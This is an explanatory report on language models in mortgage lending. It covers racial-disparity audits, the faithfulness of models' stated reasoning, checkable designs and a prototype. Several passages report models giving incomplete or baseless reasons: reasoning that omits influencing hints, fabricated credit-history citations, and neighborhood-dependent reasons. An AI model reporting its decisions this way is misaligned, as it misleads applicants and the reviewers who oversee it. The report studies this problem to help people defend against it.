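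Some models generate a long passage of reasoning before their answer, and a lender could save it for reviewers. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that this reasoning acknowledged influences that the visible answer left out. The reasoning is still incomplete. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites earlier research in which the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged some kinds of misleading hint as little as 25% of the time. These rates are also hard to measure, since *Lie to Me* got 69.7% with one scoring method and 82.6% with another.

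Some evidence suggests that larger models explain their own predictions better. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which change to a text would reverse their prediction, then made the change. Each doubling in model size was associated with a 12-point increase in how often the prediction reversed. But a model can correctly name one decisive factor and still omit others.

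### What have audits for racial disparity found?

*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on mortgage applications that real lenders had refused. Each model received two versions of each application, with the same loan and applicant finances. One version described the property's actual neighborhood, which had a high share of Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. The other described a mostly White neighborhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level.

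Three of the four models refused the actual version more often than the mostly White version. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighborhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the actual versions and 34.0% of the mostly White ones.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, made almost the same decisions for both versions but gave different reasons. It refused some New York applications from Hispanic neighborhoods in both versions. For these applications, it gave the reason "Other" for 51.3% of the actual versions and 7.7% of the versions with a mostly White neighborhood. An audit that compared only approval rates would have missed this difference.

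Some of the reasons had no basis in the application. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a model adapted for finance, cited credit history in about half of its refusals for Black neighborhoods in Georgia, although the prompt contained none. It did so more often for the actual neighborhood (52.6%) than for the mostly White one (45.9%). A lender that copied this reason into an adverse action notice would break the rule that stated reasons must be accurate.

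The audit probably overstates the risk for a careful lender. Its prompts left out credit scores and stated the neighborhood's minority population share, and the models it tested were much smaller than the best available. No human reviewed the results.

Other studies disagree about how large the disparities are and whom they favor. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) found that several generations of models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for identical white ones. Arcuschin and colleagues found effects in favor of minority applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann tested 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in racially associated names and found no gap in approvals. But they could reverse nearly all the decisions in some sets by amplifying racial information inside the model, which shows that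 the model still contained this information even though it normally had no visible effect.

Bowen and colleagues found that simple changes to the prompt reduced disparities, but instructions to be fair don't do this reliably. In the neighborhood audit, telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the area's demographics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling Qwen2.5-7B in general terms to be fair raised its average gap from 4.1 to 6.8. A lender therefore has to test its own model with its own prompt, and compare the reasons as well as the decisions.

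### How can a lender make the text checkable?

Lenders can limit what the language model does and keep a record that reviewers can compare with its text.

| Design | What a reviewer can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A separate statistical model estimates the risk | Whether the text matches the score and its feature attributions | The score itself may be wrong |
| The text cites a page for each fact | Whether the page contains the stated figure | The text may ignore a page that contradicts it |
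| Code applies the policy rules | Which rules the application failed, and on what figures | A wrong input still gives a wrong result |
| A log stores everything the system used | Whether the same inputs give the same result | The system may reproduce a mistake exactly |

For the earlier applicant whose payroll report showed a lower income than the application form, a language model could find both figures and cite their pages. Code would then calculate the debt-to-income ratio with each figure and check both ratios against the cap. The model would describe the conflict without doing the arithmetic or deciding which rule applies.

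The code should also give the language model every rule that the application failed. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) tested 20 models on refusals that followed fixed rules, such as those for public benefits. In one case, an applicant for public housing had too many assets and owned a suitable home, and either was enough for refusal. Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets. That reason was true, but an applicant who reduced their assets would be refused again because of the home. Similarly, a reviewer who corrected one error in a loan file might approve the loan without noticing a second failed rule.

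When a refusal had several reasons, the most capable models named enough of them to make a reversal possible in 92% to 99% of cases. This fell to an average of 84% when there were four or more reasons. Three smaller models averaged 95% when the prompt included the full list.

A useful log would include the documents, the prompt, any past cases the model saw, the model version, its settings and the text it originally wrote. In an opinion article, *AI Trust Gaps Challenge Mortgage Rep and Warrant Model*, Chang (2026) warns that varying outputs and layers of vendors can leave lenders unable to reconstruct why they refused a loan or defend themselves against buyback claims. If a vendor withdraws a model, the lender can't rerun it and needs to have kept the original text. The 2026 guidance on model risk doesn't help American banks with this because it excludes generative AI.

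### CredWise, a prototype

*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype that uses several of these designs. A statistical model trained on LendingClub loans estimates the default risk, and a second step calibrates the probability. Other tools calculate feature attributions, find relevant sections of the lending policy, and run read-only database queries. Routing software sends each question to the right tool. Policy passages can't change the risk estimate. The reviewer gets the results with their sources kept separate and makes the decision.

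In tests, the best search method ranked the right policy section first for 26 of 28 questions. The software sent 43 of 45 requests to the right tool, and all six database queries worked. Tiwari tested the complete package on one borrower with a calibrated default risk of 61% and confirmed that all the expected parts were present.

These tests show that the parts can work together, but no reviewers took part, so the tests can't show whether the package helps people catch errors or just makes them more confident. Tiwari also didn't measure the accuracy of the generated text. The search tool covers the lending policy rather than pay stubs or bank statements, so the prototype doesn't show how well a system could cite an applicant's own documents.

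A weak prediction can also come with traceable evidence. Of the 22,091 borrowers from 2018 whom the model classed as likely defaulters, 74% repaid. Its probabilities had an average squared error of 0.127, compared with 0.133 for giving every borrower that year's average default rate. A reviewer would need to see the model's track record alongside the explanation.

### Do written reasons help reviewers or mislead them?

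The best argument for written reasons is that reviewers can check them. Rastogi asked small open models to explain why they had rejected one of several answers to a trivia question. About 32% of their specific complaints were that a text lacked something it contained. Anyone could find these mistakes by reading the text. Similarly, a reviewer can check a credit memo's claim that there is no record of rent payments against the bank statements. A reason code such as "insufficient credit history" gives the reviewer less to check.

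Reviewers may also do better if they ask whether a reason would change the result, not only whether it is true. Arunkumar had three language models rate explanations of refusals. The models gave 84% to 89% of the explanations high ratings when asked whether the reasons were correct, but these ratings barely distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. The best of the three models told useful from useless almost perfectly when asked whether acting on the explanation would reverse the refusal. For a loan, rerunning the model and the rules with corrected data gives a firmer answer.

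The main argument against written reasons is that fluent text can increase trust without making the recommendation more accurate, as it seems to have done for the evaluators of innovation proposals. Accurate citations could make this worse, because a reviewer who has confirmed ten figures in a memo may trust its conclusion even if the recommendation depended on something not in the memo. Finding such an influence requires testing the model on many altered applications, which is a job for validators.

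The argument for written reasons seems stronger when the language model has no part in the recommendation. If the text omits something, it doesn't hide what drove the decision, because the reviewer can still see the score, its attributions and the failed rules. None of these studies tested loan reviewers reading a language model's memo, so how much the text would help or mislead them is unknown.

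Checking a memo also takes time. If a memo makes 20 factual claims and two are false, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one of the false ones. Software could compare all 20 with the cited pages, leaving the reviewer more time for questions that need judgment, such as whether a gap in employment matters.
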